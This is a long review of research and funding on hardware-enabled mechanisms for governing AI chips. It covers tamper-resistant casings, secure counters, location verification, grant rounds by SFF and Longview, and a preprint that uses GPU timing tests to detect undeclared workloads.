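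As a defence, a chip could encrypt everything it sends, and an authority could issue decryption keys only to chips in a permitted group. Nvidia's H100 chip had circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic. O'Gara and colleagues thought later generations might do the same for the fast links, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation now does. Cloud customers want this encryption because it protects their models from theft, so the market has supplied some of the hardware a governance scheme would need. But encryption limits the size of a cluster only if someone other than the owner controls the keys, and cloud customers have no reason to ask for that.

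Some chips in a large cluster fail and have to be replaced, so a system that works only with a fixed group of chips needs a secure way to accept genuine replacements. An owner could try to exploit that procedure to add extra chips.

The paper describes a conflict between verifying a chip's location and protecting AI models from theft. Some AI developers want to disconnect their data centres from outside networks so that nobody can steal their models remotely, but a chip that has to answer timed challenges over the internet must stay connected. Satellite links might replace some of the internet traffic, though they would require antennas and access fees. Ordinary GPS is a poor choice because an owner can fake its signals. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has an authenticated service that may be harder to fake.

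### Counters, meters and clocks

The paper also has a chapter on eight kinds of component and related protections, from secure memory to backup power. The chapter covers practical details that most policy reports leave out.

Offline licensing, for example, needs a counter that can only go up. If the owner could reset it, the count would no longer show how much licensed computing time was left. The count also has to survive a power cut, which means saving it in flash memory. But writing to flash is slow, and frequent writing wears it out, so a chip can't save the count after every operation.

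The proposed design keeps the running count in fast memory and copies it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy to save the latest value if the power failed. Without it, an owner who cut the power just before each save would get almost an hour of unrecorded use every time. For a count that changes rarely, such as the number of licences used, the chip could instead permanently burn a tiny fuse for each new one, so switching the chip off wouldn't reset the count.

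AI chips already count operations and memory transfers, and programmers use these counts to find out why their software is slow. But users can reset the counters, so a regulator can't rely on them. A secure meter would count the same things but allow a reset only in specified circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed.

With a secure clock, licences could expire on a given date, so an owner could not collect many and use them all at once. The owner might tamper with the power supply or change the temperature to make the clock run slow. The chip would therefore have to correct for temperature and pressure, and perhaps delete its keys if the sensors gave strange readings.

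These are recognisable engineering problems, and a laboratory could build a counter and try to make it miscount. O'Gara and colleagues describe designs but do not build or test any.

### Tests of tamper protection

O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to find out how well existing components resist tampering by an owner who has physical access, and then to try known protections on chips with the power consumption, clock speeds and packaging of AI hardware. They warn that this second step may be difficult without help from the companies that design the chips, and suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture.

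The advice to use an FPGA is useful for an academic who can't get Nvidia's cooperation. But the results would leave some doubt, because the heat and packaging that make an AI chip hard to protect are also hard to reproduce on a different kind of chip.

Besides casings like Immler's, the paper suggests broadcasting radio waves inside an enclosure and looking for changes in how they reflect. Once a sensor detects an intrusion, the device could wipe its keys or blow fuses, as in the original flexHEG design. It could also ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a mixture of very small reactive particles, to destroy the chip with heat.

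False alarms are expensive when the response is drastic. If each casing gives one false alarm in ten years, a cluster with 10,000 casings would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. No company would accept a system that destroyed a chip each time. Measuring a casing's false-alarm rate over months of heat and vibration would be worthwhile, although it might be a less attractive project than breaking into one.

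Companies are producing large numbers of AI chips without these protections, so O'Gara and colleagues particularly value anything that can be added to existing chips. They consider large changes to chip designs less promising because these could take years to reach production. Yet secure meters, better-isolated TEEs and some of their other components would probably need new designs. University laboratories are better suited to studying casings and attacks on current products, because they can't redesign a commercial AI chip but can work on one they have bought.

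The paper also argues that the short life of AI chips, which it estimates at about three years, offers some protection. If each generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to keep starting again. Academics who spend two years on an attack may likewise publish it when data centres are already replacing the chip.

### An agenda paper with hardware authors

The chapters on the four mechanisms end with 24 open questions: four on reporting workloads, seven on connections between chips, eight on location and five on licensing. They vary in how ready they are for laboratory testing. The question of whether secure memory can stop an owner from reading a chip's private key is nearly ready, while the authors call the question of how a regulator should issue licences primarily a policy one.

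None of the 24 questions gives an attacker a budget or a deadline. One specifies security against "moderately resourced actors", which a policy reader will probably find clear enough, but an experimenter would have to decide how much money and equipment that means. This is surprising because the many specialists involved routinely state the attacker's abilities in their own papers. The paper does adopt the CNAS categories of minimal, covert and overt adversaries, but doesn't assign a category to each question.

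So the paper belongs with the agendas despite its hardware authors. It still explains what might go wrong better than most lists do, probably partly because of those authors.

The academics also put their names to political positions as well as technical advice. The paper assumes that large-scale AI computing must be governable under rules agreed by democratic nations, and argues that government bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety. A researcher could find the engineering interesting but disagree with both positions, so asking them to co-write the paper may have been a larger request than inviting them to the workshop.

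### Machine-learning and policy venues

On 19 July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues gave a ten-minute spotlight talk on their paper at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. The paper also has a journal version. Another workshop in the series followed in Seoul in 2026.

ICML is a good place to find people who train models, and they could help with questions such as how to recognise a training run from its pattern of computation. Fewer people who attack chips probably attend, so a talk there gave the hardware authors a new audience but did little to make their own colleagues aware of the problem.

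According to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers met in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised the event with CNAS, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The agenda included hardware-enabled governance, export controls, safety evaluations, data-centre security, energy and defence. The attendance figure doesn't show how many hardware-security specialists came.

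### The subject enters a hardware-security seminar

Two of the academics from August 2024, Bhasin and Picek, have since brought the idea to their own field by organising a seminar with Kota Yoshida of the Japanese research institute AIST. NII Shonan Meeting's *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security* describes the plan for the seminar, which is set for 14 to 17 September 2026 at Shonan Village Center in Japan.

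The seminar is mainly about the use of AI in hardware security. Machine learning can, for instance, improve side-channel attacks and help attackers predict the keys that some devices derive from manufacturing differences. Only one sentence, at the end of the background discussion, mentions hardware-enabled mechanisms, and it repeats part of the abstract of the August 2024 group's paper almost word for word. The 13 listed topics don't include these mechanisms, though two are close to them, vulnerabilities in AI accelerators and secure hardware foundations for AI applications.

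The result was only one sentence, but it was in the plan for a meeting where the other participants would be hardware-security researchers. The organisers planned to ask participants in advance which challenges they wanted to discuss, so a participant who cared about verifying AI training could have proposed it as a topic. They also planned to hold brainstorming sessions on the challenges and collect the results in a report.

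The organisers' description also suggests why AI governance has to compete for hardware-security researchers' attention. AI has given these researchers plenty of new problems they can work on without making a policy argument or touching governance, such as developing faster attacks on cryptographic chips and better ways to find bugs.

### Berkeley's plans for demonstrations

The Future of Life Institute initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley in 2026 on verifying future international agreements about AI. Petrie, who worked at the institute, and Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, had both taken part in the August 2024 group. But the Berkeley participants spent much of their time on what to build and who could build it.

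The participants mostly agreed on an outline for a verification system. The owner of a data centre would declare what its chips were computing. The other side would check the declaration with devices added to the data centre and with a separate computing cluster that tightly limits what data can leave. The devices could include network taps, which observe traffic between machines. The system is meant to work between rival great powers without either having to trust the other's chips.

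This avoids a weakness of schemes that rely on attestation. Stealing an AI chip's signing key gains a cheater much less if nobody trusts the chip's signature. But both sides now have to trust the taps and the checking cluster, so those become the targets. A tap could also be used to steal an AI company's models. The participants discussed how to avoid creating such openings, move confidential data safely into the checking facility, and keep people from physically accessing its sensitive parts.

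The participants also found a possible conflict over encryption. To resist the most capable state attackers, an AI company may have to encrypt the traffic inside its data centre. A tap would then record unreadable data. They considered ways round this.

Interest grew in small demonstrations built from parts already on sale. These could use smartNICs, which are network cards with their own processors and are easier to experiment with, or custom FPGAs, which have better security properties. Either would give an outside team of hardware-security researchers something to attack, which the August 2024 workshop didn't produce. At the time of the workshop, the demonstrations were still plans, and the participants hadn't settled the details.

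They saw shortages of people and money as two of the main obstacles. After the meeting, an appeal went out for hardware-security specialists, FPGA and network engineers, cryptographers, experts in optical chips, and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, as well as company founders, salespeople and arms-control veterans. The range is partly due to the design, because a system that watches the chips from outside needs network engineers at least as much as people who can protect the inside of a chip.

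The appeal was also for people who know the Chinese AI world. The scheme assumes that Chinese engineers would inspect the equipment and decide whether to trust it, but the participants thought hardly anyone in mainland China was working on verification for AI treaties.

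## Grant rounds for hardware-enabled mechanisms

Attacking an AI chip or building a casing for one costs more than writing a policy paper, because it requires chips, servers and measuring equipment. The Berkeley participants listed money among their main shortages. By the time they met, two philanthropic funders had invited applications for this kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in late 2024. Longview Philanthropy issued a wider call in 2025.

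### The flexHEG call of 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened its round within weeks of the interim flexHEG report and encouraged applicants to read at least the short memo on the design. SFF estimated in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* that it would distribute $1 million to $4 million. The extended deadline for applications was 6 October 2024, and SFF expected to award the grants by the end of December.

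Individuals and companies could apply if they were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. Charities could also apply from other countries, perhaps on stricter terms. SFF counts universities as charities.

SFF stated its technical goal in technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA devised to judge how close an invention is to use. At level 2, someone has described a use for the idea. By level 4, the basic parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works in its actual setting. A level 9 product has worked in actual use. SFF expected the parts of flexHEG to start between levels 2 and 4. It wanted grantees to bring them to level 6 or 7, and to build and document prototypes within 12 months.

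For a tamper-evident casing, level 7 would mean something like enclosing a working AI chip in a running data centre, exposed to heat and vibration. University groups mostly work lower on the scale, because they can publish a new result long before it works reliably, so the target suited engineering companies better. But SFF also accepted designs on paper, tests of other people's designs, and projects that challenged the assumptions behind flexHEG, so a hardware-security group could have applied for funding to show that the idea wouldn't work.

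Besides the flexHEG design's secure processor and tamper detection, SFF wanted an offline power source, presumably so that an attacker couldn't disable the protections by unplugging the machine. Immler's casing addresses this problem without a battery. The call allowed such alternatives by inviting better ways to achieve the same functions.

SFF required the hardware to resist attackers with a state's resources, but didn't require it to be unbreakable. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so it would probably be enough if attackers needed a separate, expensive physical attack for each chip, with a high chance of failure. This standard is close to Rohlf's condition for the cost of attacks and has the same weakness when an owner needs to break only a few chips to link two clusters.

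SFF gave two examples of what a grantee might deliver. One was a prototype, with a video of it working, the software and schematics, and an account of how the team built it. SFF suggested a post on Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts. The other was a report with a detailed design, or a critique and revision of an existing design. In both cases the applicant would set the criteria for success in advance. Neither example included a peer-reviewed paper. A grantee could write one, but it would have been extra work within a 12-month project.

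Grantees had to release their work as open source by default, which fits what USENIX Security already expects of authors. SFF allowed exceptions for work such as the design of tamper-evident parts, which might protect less well if everyone knew how they worked. That exception conflicts with the purpose of flexHEG, which is to let rival governments trust the device by inspecting it. Hardware-security researchers also tend to distrust protections that depend on secrecy, and reviewers can't assess a casing that the authors won't describe.

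SFF was also willing to pay for speed. Applicants explained how extra money could help them finish sooner, and SFF might then offer a bonus for meeting agreed dates. A company can use such an offer to hire a contractor, but a professor whose students do most of the laboratory work would find it harder to use.

### Who got the recommendations

Four evaluators assessed the applications, and two, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named. The money came from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. For each application, evaluators estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at different levels of funding. The funders decided how much to rely on each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. SFF designed this process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes.

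The results in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) slightly exceeded the top of the estimate.

| Recipient | Kind | Jaan Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Blake Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
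| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
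| Mila | Academic AI institute | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |

The three companies account for about 74% of the total, and the universities and Mila for about 25%. Amodo Design alone was due more than all the academic institutions together. SFF hasn't published a list of applicants, so it isn't clear whether the evaluators preferred companies or whether few universities applied.

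The Future of Life Institute supplied about 94% of the academic money and funded no companies. Borgeson supplied the rest of the academic money, and Tallinn funded only companies. Without the institute, academics would have received $66,000, assuming the other two funders made the same choices.

Tallinn has no general objection to funding universities. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations, his money was also meant for Brown, Cambridge and the Australian National University in the main 2024 round. The split may have a practical cause, such as one funder being able to pay a company more easily, but SFF doesn't explain it.

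Researchers from several of the universities attended the Center for AI Safety's workshop in August 2024, about two months before the deadline. Immler works at Oregon State, Schaumont and Sunar at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and Holcomb at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. This overlap suggests that the workshop helped the round find academics, who don't usually follow the channels through which a funding call alone would have reached them. It doesn't prove that these four applied, because SFF names the institutions but not the professors.

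### Which grants were paid

These are recommendations, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if the funders found them difficult or slow to arrange. SFF's list of all its rounds still has the same nine entries at the same amounts, but these are also recommendations, so SFF's announcements don't show whether any of the nine recipients got the money.

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists that year's programme as "Funds allocated" and mentions the flexHEG round, but names none of the round's recipients. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* reports grants to charities totalling $7.26 million that year. The institute's $1 million share of the flexHEG funding would be about a seventh of that, if the institute counted it in 2024.

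The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in its accounts that it had only $43,000 in grants still to pay at the end of 2025, so it probably didn't owe the universities much by then. It may have paid them, but the figure would be the same if some grants had fallen through or if the institute hadn't recorded the recommendations as debts. A paper in which a recipient thanks the funder would be much better evidence of payment.

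Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether the recipients delivered. SFF asked applicants for clear conditions of success and a delivery date, and said it might write clearer ones into the grant agreement. But it hasn't published those conditions, and its table lists the purpose of almost every grant as "General support".

### Money outside the open call

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also funded flexHEG prototypes without inviting applications. Its Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn and two advisers discuss ideas with a few anonymous voters, approaches people it would like to support. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page lists $500,000 in 2024 for the company Saturn Data and $200,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong. It also lists $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros twice, which could be two grants or a duplicate entry.

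That makes $800,000 or $900,000, not far below the $1,016,000 that the open round recommended for four universities. The committee's list shows grants it has made, while the open round's results are recommendations. People the funders already knew could therefore get substantial sums without competing, while hardware-security academics, most of whom the funders didn't know, had to apply through the open call.

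The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no second flexHEG round. Since the first, hardware projects have competed with every other kind of applicant in SFF's annual round. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in total recommendations, including $186,000 for Ulyssean, a company that makes tools for AI verification and security.

Hardware projects did better in 2026, when Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,174,000 for Trustless TEE (a project on trusted execution environments), $598,000 for TamperSec and $338,000 for Ulyssean. This was TamperSec's second recommendation, which suggests that the funders were satisfied with its work under the first.

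Both rounds include universities, but none of the university entries describes hardware-security research. Stanford's, for example, is for using the proof-checking software Lean to verify AI. In 2025, SFF recommended about $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, slightly more than it had recommended for the four universities in the flexHEG round. The RAND money was for general support, so most of it may not have gone to work on chips.

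### What Longview asked of an academic

Longview Philanthropy ran a call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms that closed on 6 June 2025 and was open to anyone from any country. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, casings that could go around existing GPUs, attempts to break old and new protections, workshops, and an organisation to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs).

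Applicants first sent an expression of interest of at most 300 words, which Longview suggested should take less than an hour. Longview aimed to reply within a month and to decide within three months of receiving a full application. Applicants didn't need a finished plan, because Longview offered to help strong candidates develop one and to pair them with collaborators. The pairing may have been the most useful part for hardware-security professors, who might know how to extract a key from a GPU but not which keys would matter to an export-control agency.

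The full application was more demanding. A proposal had to apply to Nvidia's current leading GPUs without slowing them down or heating them up too much, and it had to work on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. An applicant who followed O'Gara and colleagues' advice to start with FPGAs would have had to explain how the results would carry over to an Nvidia chip.

Longview prioritised mechanisms deployable within one to five years, preferably through a firmware update or an addition to existing chips. Many hardware-security academics design new processors with better built-in protections, which would have been a poor fit. The preference makes sense for a funder that expects rapid progress in AI, because a processor that reaches data centres in the 2030s may be too late to help with a treaty that governments need sooner.

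Applicants also had to show a path to adoption. Longview assumed that big chipmakers might eventually make the mechanisms, and it saw four ways for outsiders to contribute. They could build something usable soon, demonstrate that a mechanism is feasible, answer technical questions for later developers, or write protocols for using the mechanisms in software. Answering technical questions is ordinary academic research, but applicants who proposed it still needed a concrete plan for influencing industry, which is not required for hardware-security conferences.

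One criterion required proposals to specify whether they protected against minimal, covert or overt adversaries, a detail missing from the August 2024 workshop's open questions.

### Paying people to break things

Adversarial testing was probably the closest match to what hardware-security researchers already do. Longview wanted to know how well leading AI chips protect the memory that holds secret keys, how securely they start up, and whether their attestations are reliable. It was particularly interested in flaws in the silicon itself, because the manufacturer can't fix those until the next generation of chips.

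Longview considered paying dedicated teams, running closed contests for vetted experts with plenty of time and equipment, and running contests open to everyone. The aim was to find weaknesses or to show convincingly, even to people without technical training, that there were none. Longview was therefore prepared to pay even for a failed attack, although the researchers would still have to persuade a conference to accept a paper about it.

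Anyone testing a new mechanism had to work closely with its designers. This gives the testers better information, but a regulator might then want a second test by people with no connection to the design.

### Prototypes for location and for model theft

Longview wanted a location-verification prototype that would place servers in strategic locations, communicate securely with leading Nvidia GPUs, and locate a chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. A first prototype existed, but it trusted the main processor of the machine containing the GPU, so an owner who controlled that processor might be able to make it send replies on behalf of a GPU somewhere else. Longview suggested having the GPU sign the reply itself or creating an encrypted channel from the GPU to the distant server. Longview knew the first prototype's developers and offered to introduce applicants to them.

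Another request concerned the theft of AI models. A device that stores a model could limit how fast data leaves it, which would slow a thief down. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take almost six days. A software limit is easy to write, but an insider could switch it off, so Longview wanted one that resists tampering. It proposed contests in which one side builds such a limit and the other tries to get around it.

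AI companies have their own reason to buy this device, but not to adopt offline licensing. This makes the device's path to adoption easier to describe, and may have attracted researchers to the topic who were unsure about enforcing rules on chip owners.

The most expensive item was an organisation with full-time staff to build flexHEGs. Longview considered giving it an initial $2 million to $10 million and wanted working devices in two to three years. It sought founders with industry experience of designing, making and securing hardware. The budget for the entire call was also $2 million to $10 million, so a large grant to this organisation could have left little for anyone else unless Longview found more money.

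### Longview's unpublished awards

Longview posted the call on its own website and the Effective Altruism Forum, and the same text appeared on LessWrong as *Funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms HEMs*. Many readers of the Forum and LessWrong worry about risks from AI, so the audience was friendly, but it didn't include many people who attack chips for a living. Longview may also have written to hardware-security researchers directly, which wouldn't show up on either forum.

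Longview Philanthropy hasn't published a list of the awards. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it reported directing over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects of all kinds, and said it had helped "catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Its public fund made six grants that year, and none of their descriptions mentions hardware. Longview shares reports on its private funds only with donors, which it says allows it to support confidential or riskier projects.

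One of these funds could have paid for some of the awards. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund disbursed $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, for work including research and engineering. Longview offers the full report to people considering donating more than $100,000. Without the recipients' names, we cannot tell whether universities did better than in the flexHEG round, or even whether Longview spent the minimum of $2 million.

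Confidentiality makes recruitment harder, because a hardware-security professor deciding whether to apply to a similar call would want to know whether people like her have won before. SFF's table shows this, though it doesn't show who was paid.

### Open Philanthropy and public funders

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, opened a broader call in July 2024. Its *Request for proposals* covered AI governance from law to international agreements, including technical work on governing computing resources. The funder gave CNAS's policy report *Secure, Governable Chips* as an example of research it might fund, and was also open to technical projects and traditional academic work.

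For a first grant, Open Philanthropy usually preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Its main preferences included a good track record and the backing of an established institution, both of which an experienced professor would have had. It suggested that applicants with realistic projects often have a particular audience in mind, and perhaps a place to publish. Applicants would have a better chance if they knew its views on catastrophic risk, but most hardware-security researchers had little reason to have read about them.

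It is unclear whether any government has paid university laboratories since 2025 to build or attack hardware specifically for AI governance. ARIA commissioned the 2025 flexHEG reports, but those are designs rather than laboratory studies. Longview offered to pay someone to plan a larger tamper-resistance programme of the kind that DARPA, the US military's research agency, might run, which suggests Longview didn't think an adequate public programme existed in 2025.

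### How large the university awards were

The flexHEG recommendations for universities ranged from about $78,000 for the University of Massachusetts Amherst to $512,000 for the University of Southern California. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's share of the joint grant was about $155,000. The recommendation for Mila was $29,000, which is hardly enough to fund a serious hardware project.

These sums look large compared with the field's own industry grants. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, funded research in 2026 on secure AI and data governance using hardware protections. Durham University and Indiana University shared $91,000, an average of $45,500 each, according to the consortium's *Welcome to the July 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The grant recommended for Oregon State was about six times that average, and the one for the University of Southern California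 was about eleven times.

Comparing SFF with small industry grants makes it look better than it should, because those grants usually supplement a laboratory's main income. National science agencies provide more of that income, often through grants that support a doctoral student for several years. Compared with those grants, most of the university awards would probably be ordinary in size, but the 12-month deadline would be short. A professor can't easily take on a new doctoral student for a one-year project, so she would have to assign someone who already had other work.

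The consortium chose its two winners from 35 proposals. If the other 33 were on similar subjects, AI governance funders would do well to approach the researchers who submitted them, since they already study hardware protections and are looking for money.

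## What the grant recipients have produced

Hardware papers normally include funding acknowledgements, but there are few for the flexHEG round. SFF wanted prototypes within 12 months, so results should have begun to appear by early 2026. The most substantial is a February 2026 preprint by researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the two universities due to share $233,000, but it has no acknowledgements.

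### Checking a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, wanted to know whether an outsider can tell how busy a GPU is without trusting either the GPU or the machine that houses it, called the host. (Telemetry is the collection of measurements from a distant device.)

Most HEMs rely on a part of the chip that the owner can't alter. Monfared and colleagues wanted to avoid this because an owner who controls the host can reset or forge a current GPU's usage counters, and researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, including in the attack by the Georgia Tech and Purdue team. Their alternative is to give the GPU some work and time how long it takes to return the results. A GPU that is also running an AI model has less capacity to spare, so it should return them more slowly.

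The outsider, called the challenger in the paper, might have an easier job in practice if the host is trustworthy or has a working TEE, or if both machines are running in Nvidia's protected mode. The paper discusses these cases but concentrates on the hardest one, in which the owner may have modified everything.

### Four kinds of work

Hash puzzles are the basis of Bitcoin mining. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from its input in a way nobody can predict. The challenger sends a fresh random number, and the GPU has to find an input that, combined with that number, produces a hash below a target. The GPU can only guess, so if each guess succeeds with probability *p* and it makes *R* guesses a second, it needs 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average. The challenger can check the answer by computing one hash. The hash function was chosen to use a lot of memory, which makes it harder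 for the GPU's owner to send the puzzle to a cheap specialised chip.

The timing depends heavily on luck. A GPU may find an answer almost immediately or take several times the average, and time already spent guessing doesn't shorten the expected wait.

Sequential delay functions remove most of this luck. The GPU takes a number *g* and squares it *T* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *N*. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so thousands of processor cores can't finish a chain faster than one core can. Someone who knew the two prime factors of *N* could take a shortcut, so the owner must not know them. The GPU also returns a short proof, which the challenger can check without repeating the squarings. The GPU runs many separate chains at once to keep all its cores busy.

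Matrix multiplication targets tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The GPU generates two random matrices, multiplies them and hashes the result, repeating this until it gets a hash below the target. The challenger checks the winning product with Freivalds' algorithm, which takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations for matrices with *n* rows and columns, compared with about *n*<sup>3</sup> for multiplying them again. To check whether *C* is *A* times *B*, the challenger picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes all five of the challenger's checks at most once in 32 times.

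Tensor cores round their results, so a correct matrix product can fail the comparison. The suggested fixes are to use exact arithmetic or to accept small differences.

The memory residency test, by contrast, doesn't require the GPU to compute all the time. The challenger first fills much of the GPU's memory with random data that the owner can't compress. It then sends a new random number at an unpredictable moment and asks for a hash that depends on both that number and the stored data. A GPU that still holds the data can answer quickly. If the owner has moved the data into the host's memory to make room for an AI model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer comes late.

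### The pass mark

For the three continuous tests, the challenger chooses a minimum rate, λ<sub>min</sub>, at which the GPU must complete rounds. It adds up the times of the valid rounds, after subtracting an allowance for network delay, and divides by the number of rounds. The GPU passes if the average time is at most 1/λ<sub>min</sub>.

In an example with invented numbers, a minimum rate of 2 rounds a second allows an average of 0.5 seconds a round. A GPU that takes 4.6 seconds over ten rounds averages 0.46 seconds and passes. One that takes 5.8 seconds averages 0.58 seconds and fails, so the challenger would suspect it was busy with something else.

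This rule suits delay functions, whose times vary little, better than hash puzzles. A GPU solving hash puzzles at exactly 2 a second would still, by chance, take more than 5 seconds over ten rounds about 46% of the time and more than 5.8 seconds about 28% of the time. A regulator who applied the rule to hash puzzles would accuse many innocent owners.

In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a version that allows for luck. The GPU passes if its total time over *n* rounds is at most

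χ²<sub>2*n*, 1−α</sub> / (2λ<sub>min</sub>) + *nt*<sub>0</sub>

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the network allowance for each round and α is the chance of wrongly failing a GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate. The χ² term is a value from a standard statistical table. With the invented numbers above, α at 5% and no network delay, the limit for ten rounds is about 7.9 seconds. The GPU that took 5.8 seconds now passes.

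The more generous limit also makes cheating easier. A GPU working at half the minimum rate would pass a ten-round test about a quarter of the time and a twenty-round test about 7% of the time. The paper recommends about twenty rounds or more. The extra rounds make the test slower, but the challenger can repeat it any number of times.

### Tests on a T4 and an H100

Monfared and colleagues tested the hash puzzles and delay functions on an Nvidia T4, and matrix multiplication and memory residency on an H100, a newer and much larger data-centre GPU. In each case they compared the GPU's answers when it was otherwise idle with its answers while it was running language models of different sizes.

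| Test | Part of the GPU it loads | GPU | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | A model using about 2 GB of memory slowed the answers, and one using about 9 GB slowed them more |
| Delay functions | General-purpose cores | T4 | Times varied much less than for hash puzzles, and shifted when a model competed for the same cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
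| Memory residency | The GPU's own memory | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory |

The memory result is the most convincing. It comes from 550 measurements with 60 GB of stored data, and the two sets of times don't overlap. A signal in optical fibre could circle the earth in about 200 milliseconds, so a challenger could see a gap of 350 milliseconds from another continent. The test was also run remotely, and the GPU was allowed to read through the data shortly before the challenge, which sped up the answers but didn't hide the difference. Running a model with 72 billion parameters alongside the test pushed some of the stored data out of the GPU's memory, and the answers came visibly late.

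The tests also use resources that an owner needs to run a permitted model. In ten-minute measurements, the three continuous tests increased the GPU's power consumption and slowed the model down. The memory test had very little effect on power or speed, but it took up a large share of the memory. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so storing 60 GB of test data leaves only about 20 GB for the owner's work. That may be acceptable for a chip that the owner has agreed to leave idle or use for small models, but it would be a poor way to monitor a company that has permission to run large ones.

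### What a slow answer can't show

A late answer shows that something else is using the GPU, but that could be a forbidden training run or a permitted chatbot. The challenger would therefore need to know what load to expect, perhaps from a declaration by the owner. Detecting secret training is one of the main reasons given for these tests, but the competing models in the experiments were generating text, so the results don't show how a training run would affect response times.

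The owner could also send the puzzles to a different machine. Ordinary processors and specialised chips would probably answer too slowly, at least for some of the tests. To rule out other models of GPU, the paper proposes a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in each model's arithmetic. But two H100s have the same fingerprint, so one could answer for the other, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious gap for an export-control agency, because a company could use an undeclared H100 to answer the puzzles while its declared H100 trained an AI model.

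Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they set no pass thresholds for particular hardware and didn't measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an owner or miss a violation. They call the measurements heuristic indicators rather than proof, and leave the problem of owners adapting to the tests for future work. They also warn that the timing measurements could reveal something about a customer's workload. Random delays might protect the customer but would presumably make the measurements less useful.

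This is a preprint with measurements. It lists no conference or journal, and it's unclear whether referees have since accepted it. Referees would probably want error rates and a determined attempt to cheat, but the work is much closer to a publishable hardware paper than a research agenda is.

The preprint's link to the grant is likely but unproven. Its authors are Saleh Monfared, Fatemeh Ganji and Shahin Tajik of Worcester and Daniel Holcomb of Amherst, the two universities named in the award. Holcomb also took part in the August 2024 workshop, and the preprint cites the flexHEG memo and reports. But Worcester's Schaumont and Sunar attended the workshop and aren't among the authors, so the money may have gone to other people at Worcester. The tests also differ from the flexHEG design in using neither a secure processor nor a casing. The call did allow other approaches, though, and a university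 can try this one on existing GPUs without Nvidia's help.

### Oregon State's casings

The $271,000 recommended for Oregon State University was probably for Vincent Immler's group. Immler and Kulp had just attended the August 2024 workshop, and few academics have more relevant experience. According to Immler's university profile, *Vincent Immler*, a paper on his tamper-evident casing won the best paper award at HOST in 2018, and he later worked on cryptanalysis for a German government agency. Neither the profile nor his research site, also titled *Vincent Immler*, mentions the grant.

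An obvious project would have been to adapt the casing to an AI chip. Cooling is one difficulty, and Reuel and colleagues point to another, the fast connections between chips. These have to pass through the casing, and an attacker might get in through any opening. The solution also has to be cheap enough to use on many chips.

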